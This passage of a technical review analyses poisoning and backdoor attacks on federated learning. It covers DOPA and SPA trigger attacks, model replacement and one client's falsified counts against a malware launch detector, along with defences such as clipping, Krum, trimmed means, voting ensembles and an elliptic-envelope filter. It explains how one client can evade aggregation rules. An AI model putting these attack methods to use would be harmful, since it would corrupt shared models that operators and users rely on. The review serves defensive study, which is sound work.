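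They think an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so 100,000 phones, or 0.01 per cent of a billion, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep updating the malicious code, because the app changes often. They argue that anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

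The researchers then measured the damage from attacks on overall accuracy, using plain averaging. The introduction to the paper gives these figures:

| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
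| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Later in the paper, the losses on handwritten characters are about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, which makes that row uncertain. The rates are also hard to interpret in the smaller systems, because 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because most rounds include no attacker. But they score each run by the best accuracy that the global model reached in any round, so a model that reached 80 per cent in round 199 and was useless from round 200 onwards would still score 80 per cent. They also acknowledge that under plain averaging, an attacker who sends an enormous update stops all further learning the first time the server picks that attacker. In the system of 34,000 clients, 0.01 per cent is three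 or four attackers. The server should pick one of them about once every 200 rounds, so the chance of this happening during the 500 rounds of training is about 92 per cent.

That score makes sense for an operator who trains a model once, tests every version and releases the best. It is much too generous for online learning, where the operator needs the current model to work. The operator could restore an earlier version after each attack, but would lose what honest clients had contributed since that version.

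The evidence is much stronger for servers that clip. At the rates of malicious clients the researchers consider realistic, attacks reduce accuracy by at most 1 percentage point under clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. In most settings the drop stayed below 1 point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. In a longer test, attackers made up 0.1 per cent of clients for 5,000 rounds, and clipping kept the drop under 5 points. Clipping's computation grows in proportion to the number of clients in a round, whereas Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number, which matters when a round has thousands of clients.

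Limiting how much data a client may use was a similarly simple defence against data poisoning. The attackers in the main tests each trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while honest clients had about 20 to 50 examples each. When attackers were limited to 100 times the honest average, the damage was negligible in the handwriting and photograph tasks, even when the server used plain averaging and 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

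Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, so their findings don't contradict the results on rare inputs. They chose these attacks because a small loss of overall accuracy affects everyone and is easy to miss. If a competitor's attack keeps a model at 80 per cent accuracy, its operator may never learn that 85 per cent was possible. In an appendix, they accept that simple data poisoning like that used by Wang and colleagues can plant a backdoor despite current defences.

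Their arguments about scale also do not apply to systems like the launch detector. One of its 247 clients is 0.4 per cent of the total, 40 times the share of compromised clients they allow for model poisoning, and every client reports every day. They do consider systems with up to 100 clients, such as groups of banks or hospitals, but think model poisoning is unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. That reasoning is reasonable for a bank that might want to cheat its partners, but less so for an intruder who has already broken into one office computer.

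### Five or ten selections from a hundred clients

More recent attacks need fewer malicious clients. In *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls one client out of 100, and the server picks ten clients per round. The attack lasts 50 rounds, so the server should pick the attacker about five times. The backdoor's trigger is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of a photograph. The attacker tunes this patch to the model in advance. The researchers measured how often the patch produced the attacker's answer over the ten rounds after the attack, and compared the result with that of A3FL, a 2023 attack, also using one client.

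| Defence, CIFAR-10 photographs | DOPA, clients' data fairly similar | DOPA, clients' data very different | A3FL, clients' data fairly similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 100% | 99.99% | 99.2% |
| Clipping to length 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Clipping to length 0.1 | 90.6% | not reported | 23.7% |
| Median of each weight | 99.9% | 76.3% | 13.4% |
| Krum | 42.8% | 46.9% | 11.2% |
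| Comparison with a trusted update (FLTrust) | 46.0% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

Qin and colleagues report success rates of 70 to 100 per cent in most settings, and ordinary accuracy usually changed by less than half a percentage point. Under several defences, the patch still worked almost every time after 2,000 rounds.

But part of that success does not come from the poisoning. A tuned patch worked 50.38 per cent of the time on a model that no attacker had touched, so such a patch is largely an ordinary adversarial example. In some runs with Krum, the server rejected all of the attacker's submissions and the patch still worked 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Krum may therefore have blocked the poisoning completely, even though the table lists a success rate of over 40 per cent for the attack. Five submissions clipped to 0.1 can together move the average by at most 5 × 0.1/10 = 0.05. They may have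 raised the patch's success rate from about 50 to 91 per cent, which is a smaller effect than the table suggests but still a serious one.

The success of the patch attack also depended on the task. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time against plain averaging, 20 per cent against the median and less than 1 per cent against Krum. The attacker must also be able to add the patch to the photograph, whereas a backdoor triggered by a Southwest plane works on unaltered photographs.

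In *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker also controlled one client out of 100, and the server picked ten clients each round. The attack began after 2,000 ordinary rounds and lasted 100 rounds, so the server picked the attacker about ten times. It succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time against six defences, which did not include plain norm clipping, on two sets of everyday photographs and one of traffic signs. An ordinary backdoor with the same number of chances succeeded 67 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence and 0.4 per cent of the time against Multi-Krum.

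SPA also tunes its trigger to the model, so some of its success may not depend on the poisoned submissions. Without the tuning, its success rate on CIFAR-10 with no defence fell from 99.9 to 68 per cent. The backdoor lasted for more than 900 rounds after the attack, but Zhu and colleagues used three malicious clients in that test.

### What this means for a phone keyboard

At the pace and scale of the Japanese run, an average phone would need about 27,000 rounds, or almost a year, to take part five times. Each time, with equal weights and clipping, it could move the average by at most S/6,500 instead of S/10. Over five selections, it would have 1/650 of the total movement that the DOPA attacker had with the same S. Honest phones would also have thousands of rounds between attacks to undo each change. Either of the 2025 attacks would be very unlikely to work from one phone at that scale.

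This estimate depends on clipping. Without clipping, one phone in a round of 6,500 can multiply its update by 6,500, so a large round offers no protection once the server has picked that phone. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, working applications in 2021 used only plain averaging to combine updates.

Operators may nevertheless clip updates to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. The usual method in federated learning is to clip every update and add noise, the same two steps that Sun and colleagues tested against backdoors. Privacy normally requires much more noise than they used, so a keyboard model trained this way should be harder for one user to poison.

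However, clipping only works against a compromised phone if something other than that phone does it. In Google's newest system, secure hardware on the server side does the training, so the operator's own code could apply the limit.

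## What can be proved about a single dishonest client

The attacks and defences described so far worked or failed on particular data, with settings the researchers chose. A proof can cover every submission a client might send, or every aggregation rule a server might use, provided the system meets the proof's assumptions. Four proofs apply to a single dishonest client, and only the last favours the server. Most of them allow the client to lie in every round and to know what the other clients are sending, which makes it a stronger attacker than a phone that the server picks once.

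### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered any server that merges the clients' submissions V₁ to Vₙ with fixed weights, none of them zero:

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

Plain averages, weighted averages and sums all have this form. Suppose client n is dishonest and wants the result to be U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

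When the server puts this into its formula, the honest terms cancel and U remains, which completes the proof. Model replacement is the same calculation but leaves out the honest terms, because a real attacker does not know them.

Choosing different weights does not help unless the server gives the dishonest client a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client is lying. The server needs a rule, such as norm clipping, that keeps a submission's influence from growing without limit as its size increases.

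### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Three other rules limit the influence of extreme submissions by ignoring them. Suppose four honest clients submit 1.7, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 for one weight, an average of 2.025, and a fifth client submits either 5 or 500.

| Rule | What the server does | Result with 5 | Result with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | adds the values and divides by five | 2.62 | 101.62 |
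| Median | takes the middle value of each weight | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the q highest and q lowest values of each weight (here q = 1) and averages the rest | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Krum | keeps the one local model that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The fifth client can still move the median anywhere from 2.0 to 2.1, and the trimmed mean anywhere from 1.93 to 2.13, depending on what it sends. The honest clients' values set these limits, so even an extreme value can't push either result past them.

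Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum. If the server prepares for f dishonest clients among n, Krum scores each local model by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest models, and keeps the model with the lowest score. In the example, which uses the two nearest models, the client at 2.1 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the client at 5 scores 2.7² + 2.9² = 15.7. A simpler rule, which sums the distances to all the other models, is enough to withstand one dishonest client, but two working together can defeat it.

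The proof for Krum assumes that n is greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one dishonest client requires at least five clients. It also assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from the same distribution. Krum does little harm when it chooses an honest model, so the proof must limit the harm from choosing a false one. A false model is chosen only if its score is no higher than any honest model's score. Each honest model's score leaves out the f + 1 models farthest from it. At most f of these are false, so at least one is honest and lies farther away than every model counted in the score. The distances in an honest model's score are therefore no greater than distances between honest models, and a false model can be chosen only if it is about as close to the honest models as they are to each other.

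The guarantee also requires the true gradient to be longer than the typical deviation of an honest gradient from it, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For one dishonest client among 100, the factor is about 14. The true gradient shrinks towards zero near convergence, so the condition fails there, and a system that never stops training spends most of its time near convergence. Larger batches of training data reduce the deviation, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

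Later work has also corrected the theory. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, pointed out that the original analysis treated the model that Krum keeps as if the server had picked it in advance, although the choice depends on the data. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measured each rule by a worst-case ratio:

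ratio = (squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average) ÷ (variance of the honest submissions)

With f dishonest clients among n, no rule can guarantee a ratio below f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.01 when f = 1 and n = 100. For Krum, the ratio is at least 0.98. Multi-Krum had no proof of robustness until this paper. If it averages 99 of the 100 models, its ratio is between 0.04 and 1.33.

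Krum's poor figure arises mainly because Krum has to keep one client's model, even when no client is near the average, and has little to do with the attacker. If 49 honest clients submit 1, and the other 50 and the dishonest client submit 0, Krum returns 0, although the honest average is almost a half.

When honest clients all draw their data from the same distribution, a dishonest client can do less damage as they gather more data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that under a trimmed mean, the error caused by dishonest clients is proportional to their share of all clients, divided by the square root of the number of examples each client holds. With more examples, honest submissions become more alike, so a false one must be closer to them to avoid being trimmed. When clients have different kinds of data, their submissions continue to differ however much data they collect.

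### The floor set by honest differences

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. The average, the median and Krum all gave about 98 per cent accuracy when the clients held similar data. When the clients held different digits, the average still gave 98.8 per cent, but Krum gave 89.9 and the median 80.4. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned mainly the most common digits.

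The proposed remedy, bucketing, averages the submissions in random pairs before applying the rule. These averages are more alike than single clients' submissions, and accuracy rose to 93.3 per cent for Krum and 95.6 per cent for the median. However, bucketing doubles the corrupted share of the inputs, because one dishonest client among 100 spoils one pair among 50.

Better rules can reduce this kind of loss, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can remove it. Their argument compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose the global model is one number x, and each client's error is half the squared distance between x and the value that best fits its data. That value is 0 for n − 1 clients, and the remaining client submits c.

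- If that client is honest, the right answer is the average of all n values, c/n.
- If it is lying, the right answer is 0.

The server receives the same submissions in both cases, so it computes the same x. The points 0 and c/n are c/n apart, so x must be at least c/(2n) from one of them.

How large c can be depends on how much honest clients differ. Heterogeneity, written ζ² in the theorem, is the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient, which in this example is

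ζ² = c² · (n − 1) / n²

If n is 100 and ζ is 1, then c is about 10, and the error is at least 10/200 = 0.05. More generally, the lower bound is about ζ/(2√n), so it falls slowly as more clients join. Training for longer does not lower it, because the argument holds even if the server has access to every client's error for every possible model. The theorem extends this bound to any share of dishonest clients, and the researchers' method comes within a constant factor of it.

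An error of 0.05 is negligible when honest clients typically differ by 1. But the n in c/(2n) should count only the clients that have data on the relevant feature, and very few clients may have data on rare words, programs or images.

| Clients with data on the feature | Error that no rule can rule out, if one client submits 10 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 |

With only two clients, the server can't tell which one is dishonest. If one sends 0 and the other sends 10, the right answer could be either, so any rule errs by at least 5 in one of the two cases.

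The launch detector is close to the bottom of this table. If the client that its researchers picked at random was typical, an average pair of programs appeared in only about three of the 247 client tables. A median would set the count for such a pair to zero, and both the median and the trimmed mean failed when Marchal and colleagues tried them on these tables. The detector also adds counts instead of averaging them, so the other clients' counts don't dilute a doubtful one. If one client reports that postgres.exe started conhost.exe 13,683 times, the honest total may or may not include those launches, and any rule is wrong by at least 6,800 launches in one of the two cases.

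The same argument applies to concept drift. If all 100 clients submitted 0 yesterday and one submits 10 today, the server can't tell from past submissions whether that client's data have changed or it is lying. If an attacker can submit only once, the server can wait to see whether the client submits 10 again tomorrow. A client whose data have changed will probably do so, but the attacker can't. However, waiting delays the model's response to every genuine change, and it fails against an intruder who keeps control of the machine.

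The proof assumes that the server has no information except what the clients send. A server that has its own trustworthy examples, or can verify what software a client ran, may be able to distinguish the two situations.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can reach the true optimum despite dishonest clients if one model suits every honest client perfectly and the dishonest share is small enough. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero, so a false one stands out more and more. They consider this realistic for very large networks, which can often fit all their training data. A perfect fit is plausible for photographs, where people agree on what is a cat, but less so for a keyboard, since one person follows "see you" with "soon" and another with "later", and no model can predict both. The result also covers only overall accuracy, and the researchers describe backdoors as an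 open problem.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, objected that the earlier bounds say almost nothing about many ordinary tasks. Those bounds put a fixed cap on how much honest gradients differ, whatever the current model, and even fitting a line by least squares can break such a cap. They let the cap grow with the gradient instead:

average squared difference ≤ G² + B² · |average gradient|²

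Under this more realistic condition, dishonest clients can take over a system before they make up half of it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts the limit at a share of 1/(B² + 2). One dishonest client among 100 exceeds this limit only when B² is above 98, but one among four exceeds it when B² is above 2. A small group of hospitals or banks with very different data is therefore far more vulnerable to one dishonest member than a large network of phones.

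Researchers are still refining the lower bound with similar constructions. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) again uses two problems that have different solutions but give the server the same merged result. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives its bound from just two honest clients, whose differences cancel when the server averages them.

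### Errors that add up over time

An online system uses its model while it is still learning, so the errors it makes on the way count as well as the final one. The usual measure is regret. In round t the server issues a global model wₜ, then new data arrive, and fₜ(wₜ) is the honest clients' average error on them. Let w* be the single fixed model that would have had the lowest total error over all T rounds, which nobody can know until the end. Then

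regret = [f₁(w₁) + … + f_T(w_T)] − [f₁(w*) + … + f_T(w*)]

The system's long-run performance depends on how fast regret grows. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and falls to 0.001 per round after a million, so the system ends up almost as good as the best fixed model. If regret grows in proportion to T, the regret per round stays constant.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, studied systems in which each client's error has a single lowest point and rises smoothly around it, like the inside of a bowl. This covers simple regression but not neural networks. Without dishonest clients, ordinary averaging achieves regret that grows like √T or even like the logarithm of T, whatever data arrive. With dishonest clients, the guarantee for a broad class of robust rules, including the median, the trimmed mean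 and Krum, contains the term

(2/μ) · C² · σ² · T

Here μ measures how steep the bowl is, C measures how well the rule resists dishonest clients, and σ measures how far an honest client's gradient can be from the average. A better rule makes the term smaller, but the term still grows with T.

An example with three clients proves that this is not just a weakness of the analysis. The first client's error is ½(w − 1)² and the second's is ½(w + 1)², so their average error is lowest at w = 0, where it is 0.5. Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The first client's error is already zero, so it submits 1, while the second submits 0.8. The dishonest client also submits 1. The median is 1, so the model stays at w = 1 in this and every later round. The average error stays at 1, which is 0.5 above the minimum, so the regret after 1,000 rounds is 500.

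In this example, regret grows in proportion to T even though the data never change. The two honest clients always favor different models, and the dishonest client only has to side with whichever one the current model already suits. Dong and colleagues present this as a result about an adversarial environment, meaning one where data may change in the most damaging way, but heterogeneity between the honest clients is enough to produce it.

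The dishonest client also has to keep lying. If it left after one round, the median of the two remaining values would be their midpoint, and the model would move a tenth of the way to 0 in each round. The regret from then on would total only about 2.6, however long the system ran. A single dishonest submission therefore causes a temporary loss in this kind of learner. This result does not carry over to a neural network, where honest training may leave a backdoor's weights unchanged.

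Regret grows more slowly if every honest client draws fresh data in every round from one distribution that never changes. Honest submissions then differ only by chance, and clients can average chance away. Instead of its latest gradient, each client uses a running average of its gradients, a technique called momentum:

running average = ν · (new gradient) + (1 − ν) · (old running average)

As the random differences cancel, honest submissions come closer together, leaving a dishonest one less room to deviate from them. With this change, Dong and colleagues proved that regret, now measured as an expected value over the random data, again grows like √T or the logarithm of T. Both conditions are necessary, since in two further three-client examples regret grows in proportion to T when clients use momentum but have different data, and when they share a distribution but don't use momentum.

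The simulations had 30 clients, 5 of them dishonest. Momentum worked as predicted when all clients drew data from the same distribution. When their distributions differed, the regret of robust rules without momentum grew in proportion to T even without an attack, and adding momentum sometimes made it worse.

The good result is thus of limited use to an operator who retrains because conditions change. To get the slowest growth, clients must shrink both the step size and ν over time, so they react less and less to new data. That is sensible if the distribution never changes, but it would make the model slow to follow concept drift. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) uses a stricter measure that compares the system with the best decision in each round. It also reports an unavoidable loss proportional to T, because differences between honest participants make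 each merged result slightly wrong and the errors accumulate.

### Separate models that vote

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate global model for each group, and has the models vote on every input. A dishonest client can completely ruin its own group's model but cannot affect the others.

Suppose 20 models vote on a photograph, and without an attack 12 would answer "cat" and 8 "dog". In the worst case, the dishonest client belongs to a group whose model would have voted "cat" and makes it vote "dog". The vote is then 11 to 9, and the answer is still "cat". One client can change at most one vote, so it can reduce a lead by at most two. Any lead of more than two votes is safe from one client, and any lead of more than 2m votes is safe from m clients. A lead of exactly 2m is also safe if ties go to the original winner.

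The proof holds whatever the data, the size of the false update or the attacker's aim, so it covers backdoors as well as general damage, in one round or in all of them. The server does not have to detect the attack. The proof does require each group's training to be repeatable, with fixed random choices, so that a group without the attacker produces the same model whether or not another group is attacked. An operator can also apply it after a possible attack. If the winning answer now leads by more than two votes, no single client can have decided it, even if one has already poisoned its group.

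Researchers measure such guarantees by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote gets right with a lead too large for the stated number of clients to overturn. Accuracy under any attack by that many clients is at least this high. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) introduced voting with randomly drawn groups of 10 clients. These groups could overlap, so one client belonged to five of them on average and could change about five votes. FLCert uses separate groups, so one client can change only one vote.

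| Method | Clients | Groups | Dishonest clients | Certified accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 100 | 1 | 1 | nearly 0% |
| *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* | 1,000 | 500, overlapping | 20 | 88% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,000 | 500, separate | 100 | 81% |
| *CARVY-FL* | 100 | 20, separate | 5 | above 80% |

The rows come from tests with different numbers of clients and different data, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. When a single model's certified accuracy is near zero, nothing is guaranteed, but attacks may still fail. *CRFL* (2021) tries to certify a single model by clipping its weights and adding noise to them. According to Cao and colleagues, its guarantee covers a backdoor that clients plant by enlarging their updates in one round, but only if the attacker makes limited changes to its training data. The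 guarantee does not cover a client that can send any update.

With more groups, the attacker has more votes to overcome, but each model learns from fewer clients and is less accurate. FLCert's 500 groups had about two clients each, and the vote was less accurate than a single global model when nobody attacked. Anyone using the system also has to store all 500 models and run them on every input, which requires a lot of storage and computation for a phone. Clients need not do more work during training, because each belongs to only one group and small groups need fewer rounds.

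The choice of groups matters when clients hold different kinds of data. In the *CARVY-FL* experiments, each client had only two of the ten digits. Random groups often lacked some digits, and their certified accuracy stayed above 80 per cent only up to two dishonest clients. *CARVY-FL* sorts clients by their first updates and builds groups that each contain all five kinds of client, which kept certified accuracy above 80 per cent with up to five dishonest clients. Grouping similar clients together gave an accuracy of only 26.7 per cent before any attack, because no model had learned to tell all the digits apart.

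*CARVY-FL* relies on what clients submit to form its groups, and acknowledges that an attacker could influence which type of client it appears to be. FLCert avoids this weakness by assigning clients with a fixed calculation on their user IDs, which they cannot change after registering. In *CARVY-FL*, a false first update might also change how the server sorts the honest clients, and so alter several groups at once. The guarantee of one vote per client assumes the groups are already fixed, so it does not cover this.

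Voting also needs an operator who controls training from the start. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) rejects voting for clients that train independently, because no one can organise them into groups.

Voting also does not solve the problem of the honest outlier, because the guarantee that one client cannot change a clear result applies even when that client is right. If only one client has correctly labelled pictures of a rare aircraft, that client can teach only one of the 20 models to recognise the aircraft, and the other 19 will outvote it.

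## Filtering falsified tables from 40,000 daily submissions

Most pairs of programs in the launch detector occur on only a few computers, so even an honest table has entries that few other clients can confirm. In October 2020, Marchal and colleagues tested whether the server could still keep out a false table. They tried merging the tables by a more robust rule than a sum, and they tried keeping the sum but discarding suspicious tables first.

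The researchers' tables came from 3,250 computers, about 13 times as many as in the first study. They calculated each attack from the tables of 15 September and tried it on the 3,149 tables of 16 September, so the simulated attacker knew only the previous day's totals. Between one and five honest clients had reported each of the five target pairs, with 2 to 24 launches in total. One target was in category 7 and the other four were in category 6 on the renumbered scale, which runs from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (most suspicious). The researchers left out the attack with negative counts, which a server can easily block.

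### Robust rules and rare pairs

In the direct attack, one client reports launches of the target pair that never happened. The researchers aimed for category 1 and recalculated the attack for each rule. The last six columns show where the pair ended up:

| Target pair | Honest clients reporting it | No attack | Sum | Normalised | Trimmed 10% | Trimmed 30% | Trimmed 50% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
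| cmd → cabarc | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| services → check_mk_agent | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| KAPS → conhost | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Teams → Outlook | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| ngentask → WerFault | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Only the median and the 50 per cent trimmed mean kept all five pairs in a suspicious category.

A median over all 3,149 tables would be zero for almost every pair, leaving the detector nothing to score. The published counts fit a different calculation, in which the server takes the median over only the clients that listed the pair and multiplies it by the number of those clients. For example, five honest clients each recorded Teams starting Outlook once, and the attacker reported a very large count. The median of these six reports is 1, and multiplying it by 6 gives the published count of 6.

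The trimmed mean dropped only the largest counts, since the many clients that never saw the pair already serve as the low ones. Rounding seems to explain its results. With four, five or six reports, 30 per cent is between 1.2 and 1.8 reports, so the server drops one, which is the attacker's. With two or three reports, 30 per cent is less than one, so the server drops nothing. The attack got through 30 per cent trimming on exactly the two pairs with only one or two honest reporters. Trimming by 10 per cent never removed anything, because no pair had ten or more reports.

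The median's success with the last pair was partly luck. One honest client had reported 2 launches of it, and the attacker reported a great many. The median of two numbers is usually their midpoint, and doubling the midpoint gives their sum. The published count of 4 suggests that the server doubled the lower number instead. The lower number happened to be the honest one, but the two reports gave no way to tell.

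None of the robust rules fully stopped the other attack, in which the client adds launches of many unrelated pairs to lower the thresholds. With a plain sum, it moved four of the five targets to category 4 and the cmd pair to category 5. With the median, all five ended up in category 4, so the median did slightly worse than no defence on the cmd pair. The attacker is usually the only client that reports the unrelated pairs, so their median is the attacker's count. Trimming sometimes kept a target pair at category 5.

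Both failures occur because the tables are sparse. Most pairs appeared in fewer than ten of the 3,149 tables. Robust rules rely on honest clients forming a majority, which they did in the network as a whole but not in every row. A single client, 0.03 per cent of the network, supplies every report of a pair that no other client has listed. When the researchers spread the direct attack over five clients, it also defeated the median and 50 per cent trimming on four of the five targets, and with ten clients it succeeded on all five.

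Marchal and colleagues expected the same problem in recommender systems, where each user interacts with only a few items. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found it there in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*. In their data from the games shop Steam, 97 per cent of the games had fewer than 200 recorded interactions with users. If the server takes a separate median for each game, an attacker only has to outnumber the honest users of that game. An attacker with 5 per cent of the accounts has 197, enough to do this for nearly every game, although a median should in theory withstand any minority. A single false account could do it only for a game that nobody else had interacted with. That would be little use to someone who wants to promote or bury a popular game, but an intruder facing the launch detector is interested in rare pairs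 anyway.

### Why normalisation can help the attacker

The first study's recommendations included normalisation, which scales each table to add up to 1. When the researchers combined it with 10 per cent trimming, the direct attack still brought four of the five pairs to category 1.

Normalisation can even make an attack easier. Suppose a busy office server honestly reports 1,000,000 launches and a laptop 100,000, while the attacker's little-used computer reports 10,000 real launches and 1,000 false ones. In a plain sum, the false launches are 0.09 per cent of the total. Normalisation gives each of the three tables equal weight, so the false launches, which are an eleventh of the attacker's table, make up 3 per cent of the global model.

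Marchal and colleagues concluded that normalisation reduces the number of false launches an attacker needs, but their counts only partly support this. With normalisation, the poisoned total was lower than under a plain sum for three of the five targets (39,699 instead of about 2.7 million for the cmd pair) but higher for the other two.

The robust rules also changed the detector when nobody was attacking it. The researchers compared how the usual and altered models categorised every pair that either model placed in category 1 or 2. The average pair moved by 0.92 categories under the median and by 1.13 under 50 per cent trimming. Some moved by as many as five, and moving a suspicious pair from category 6 to category 1 achieves what an intruder wants. This comparison treats the plain sum as correct, which favours any defence that keeps it. But F-Secure had tuned and tested the detector with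 the sum, and would have to do so again for another rule.

### Eighteen numbers for each table

Kirichenko and colleagues favoured comparing each client's new table with its past ones. The second study rejected this as too demanding for a server that often retrains on large numbers of tables, and looked instead for something that honest tables have in common. Honest tables list different programs in very different amounts, but nearly all contain very few suspicious launches.

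The researchers therefore reduced each table to 18 numbers. The server sorts a client's launches into the ten anomaly categories of the global model and sets aside category 1, which holds only common launches. For each of the other nine it calculates two shares:

sum share = launches in the category ÷ all launches in the table

maximum share = launches of the category's most frequent pair ÷ all launches in the table

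Suppose a table has 100,000 launches, including only four in category 6, where no pair occurs more than twice. The sum share is 0.004 per cent and the maximum share is 0.002 per cent. If an attacker adds 1,630 launches of one of these pairs, both shares rise to about 1.6 per cent. If the attacker adds 100 launches each of 600 other pairs in the category, the maximum share rises to about 0.06 per cent and the sum share to more than 37 per cent. The researchers designed the maximum share mainly to detect the direct attack and the sum share mainly to detect the attack through unrelated pairs.

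Tests on 500 real tables showed the same pattern. The researchers added 1,630 false launches of one pair from category 6 to each table. The maximum share in that category rose from about 0.001 per cent to between 1 and 10 per cent, while most other numbers did not change. Adding 60,862 launches of unrelated pairs raised the sum shares in categories 6 to 8 from at most about 0.001 per cent to between 1 and 50 per cent.

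### A boundary around honest tables

The researchers had plenty of honest tables, but the only poisoned ones were those they had made themselves. So they chose the elliptic envelope, a method that learns from honest examples alone. It treats each table as a point whose coordinates are its 18 numbers, assumes that honest points follow a bell curve, and draws a boundary around them. The server discards any table that falls outside.

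If the 18 numbers vary independently, the distance of a table from the centre is

distance² = ((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + … + ((x₁₈ − m₁₈)/s₁₈)²

Here x₁ to x₁₈ are the table's numbers, and m and s are each number's average and standard deviation (typical spread) among honest tables. Points at the same distance from the centre form an ellipse, or its equivalent in 18 dimensions, which tilts when some of the numbers rise and fall together. Dividing by s makes the boundary narrow for numbers that vary little among honest tables. If the honest average and standard deviation in category 6 are both 0.001 per cent, a table with 1.6 per cent lies about 1,600 standard deviations from the centre. The same rise in category 2, where honest tables vary far more, might not be unusual.

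A setting called contamination determines the size of the ellipse by setting the share of training tables left outside it. This largely lets the operator choose the false positive rate. In the week after the training period, the envelope wrongly flagged 6.1 per cent of tables with contamination set to 5 per cent, and 0.1 per cent with it set to 0.1 per cent.

A smaller ellipse catches more attacks but rejects more honest tables. In an early trial, the researchers fitted the envelope to 5,174 tables from 14 April and tested it on 500 honest tables from 17 April and 4,500 poisoned copies made with nine attacks. With contamination set to 1 per cent, the envelope caught every poisoned copy and wrongly flagged three honest tables. At 0.1 per cent, it missed 23 poisoned copies and flagged one honest table. A one-class support vector machine did slightly better, but the researchers preferred the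 envelope because it is simpler and so less likely to overfit its training data.

### The envelope and AUROR compared

For comparison, Marchal and colleagues ran AUROR, a filter introduced by Shen, Tople and Saxena in *AUROR* (2016). It compares the submissions with each other, not with a fixed profile of an honest client. For each feature, it divides the clients into two clusters by value and marks the smaller one as suspicious, on the assumption that most clients are honest. It then discards clients that fall in the smaller cluster too often, which the researchers set at four or more of the 18 features.

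Both filters faced 3,149 tables, of which the researchers had poisoned 1,000 with the same attack. Each poisoned table stands for a lone attacker on a different computer, so the share caught estimates the chance of stopping one. The envelope caught all 1,000 in every test. AUROR did not:

| Target pair | Caught by AUROR, direct attack | Caught by AUROR, unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| cmd → cabarc | 1,000 | 664 |
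| services → check_mk_agent | 875 | 956 |
| KAPS → conhost | 943 | 963 |
| Teams → Outlook | 876 | 962 |
| ngentask → WerFault | 917 | 931 |

The setup probably makes AUROR look more effective than it is, because 1,000 similar false tables form their own cluster and a single false table may not. The envelope avoids this problem by measuring each table against a boundary fixed in advance. In a test with only five poisoned tables, each carrying a fifth of the false launches, AUROR caught between two and five of them, depending on the target.

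Shen and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness. They tested AUROR on 30 users who jointly trained image classifiers, with three to nine users mislabelling their pictures, and it detected all of them. With a single malicious user, the detection rate was still 100 per cent on handwritten digits but only 60 per cent on traffic signs. They were not worried, because a single user's attack on the traffic signs succeeded only 3 per cent of the time. Their reasoning is sound for data poisoning, where one user in 30 has little effect on the model, but a single client can poison a sum of counts.

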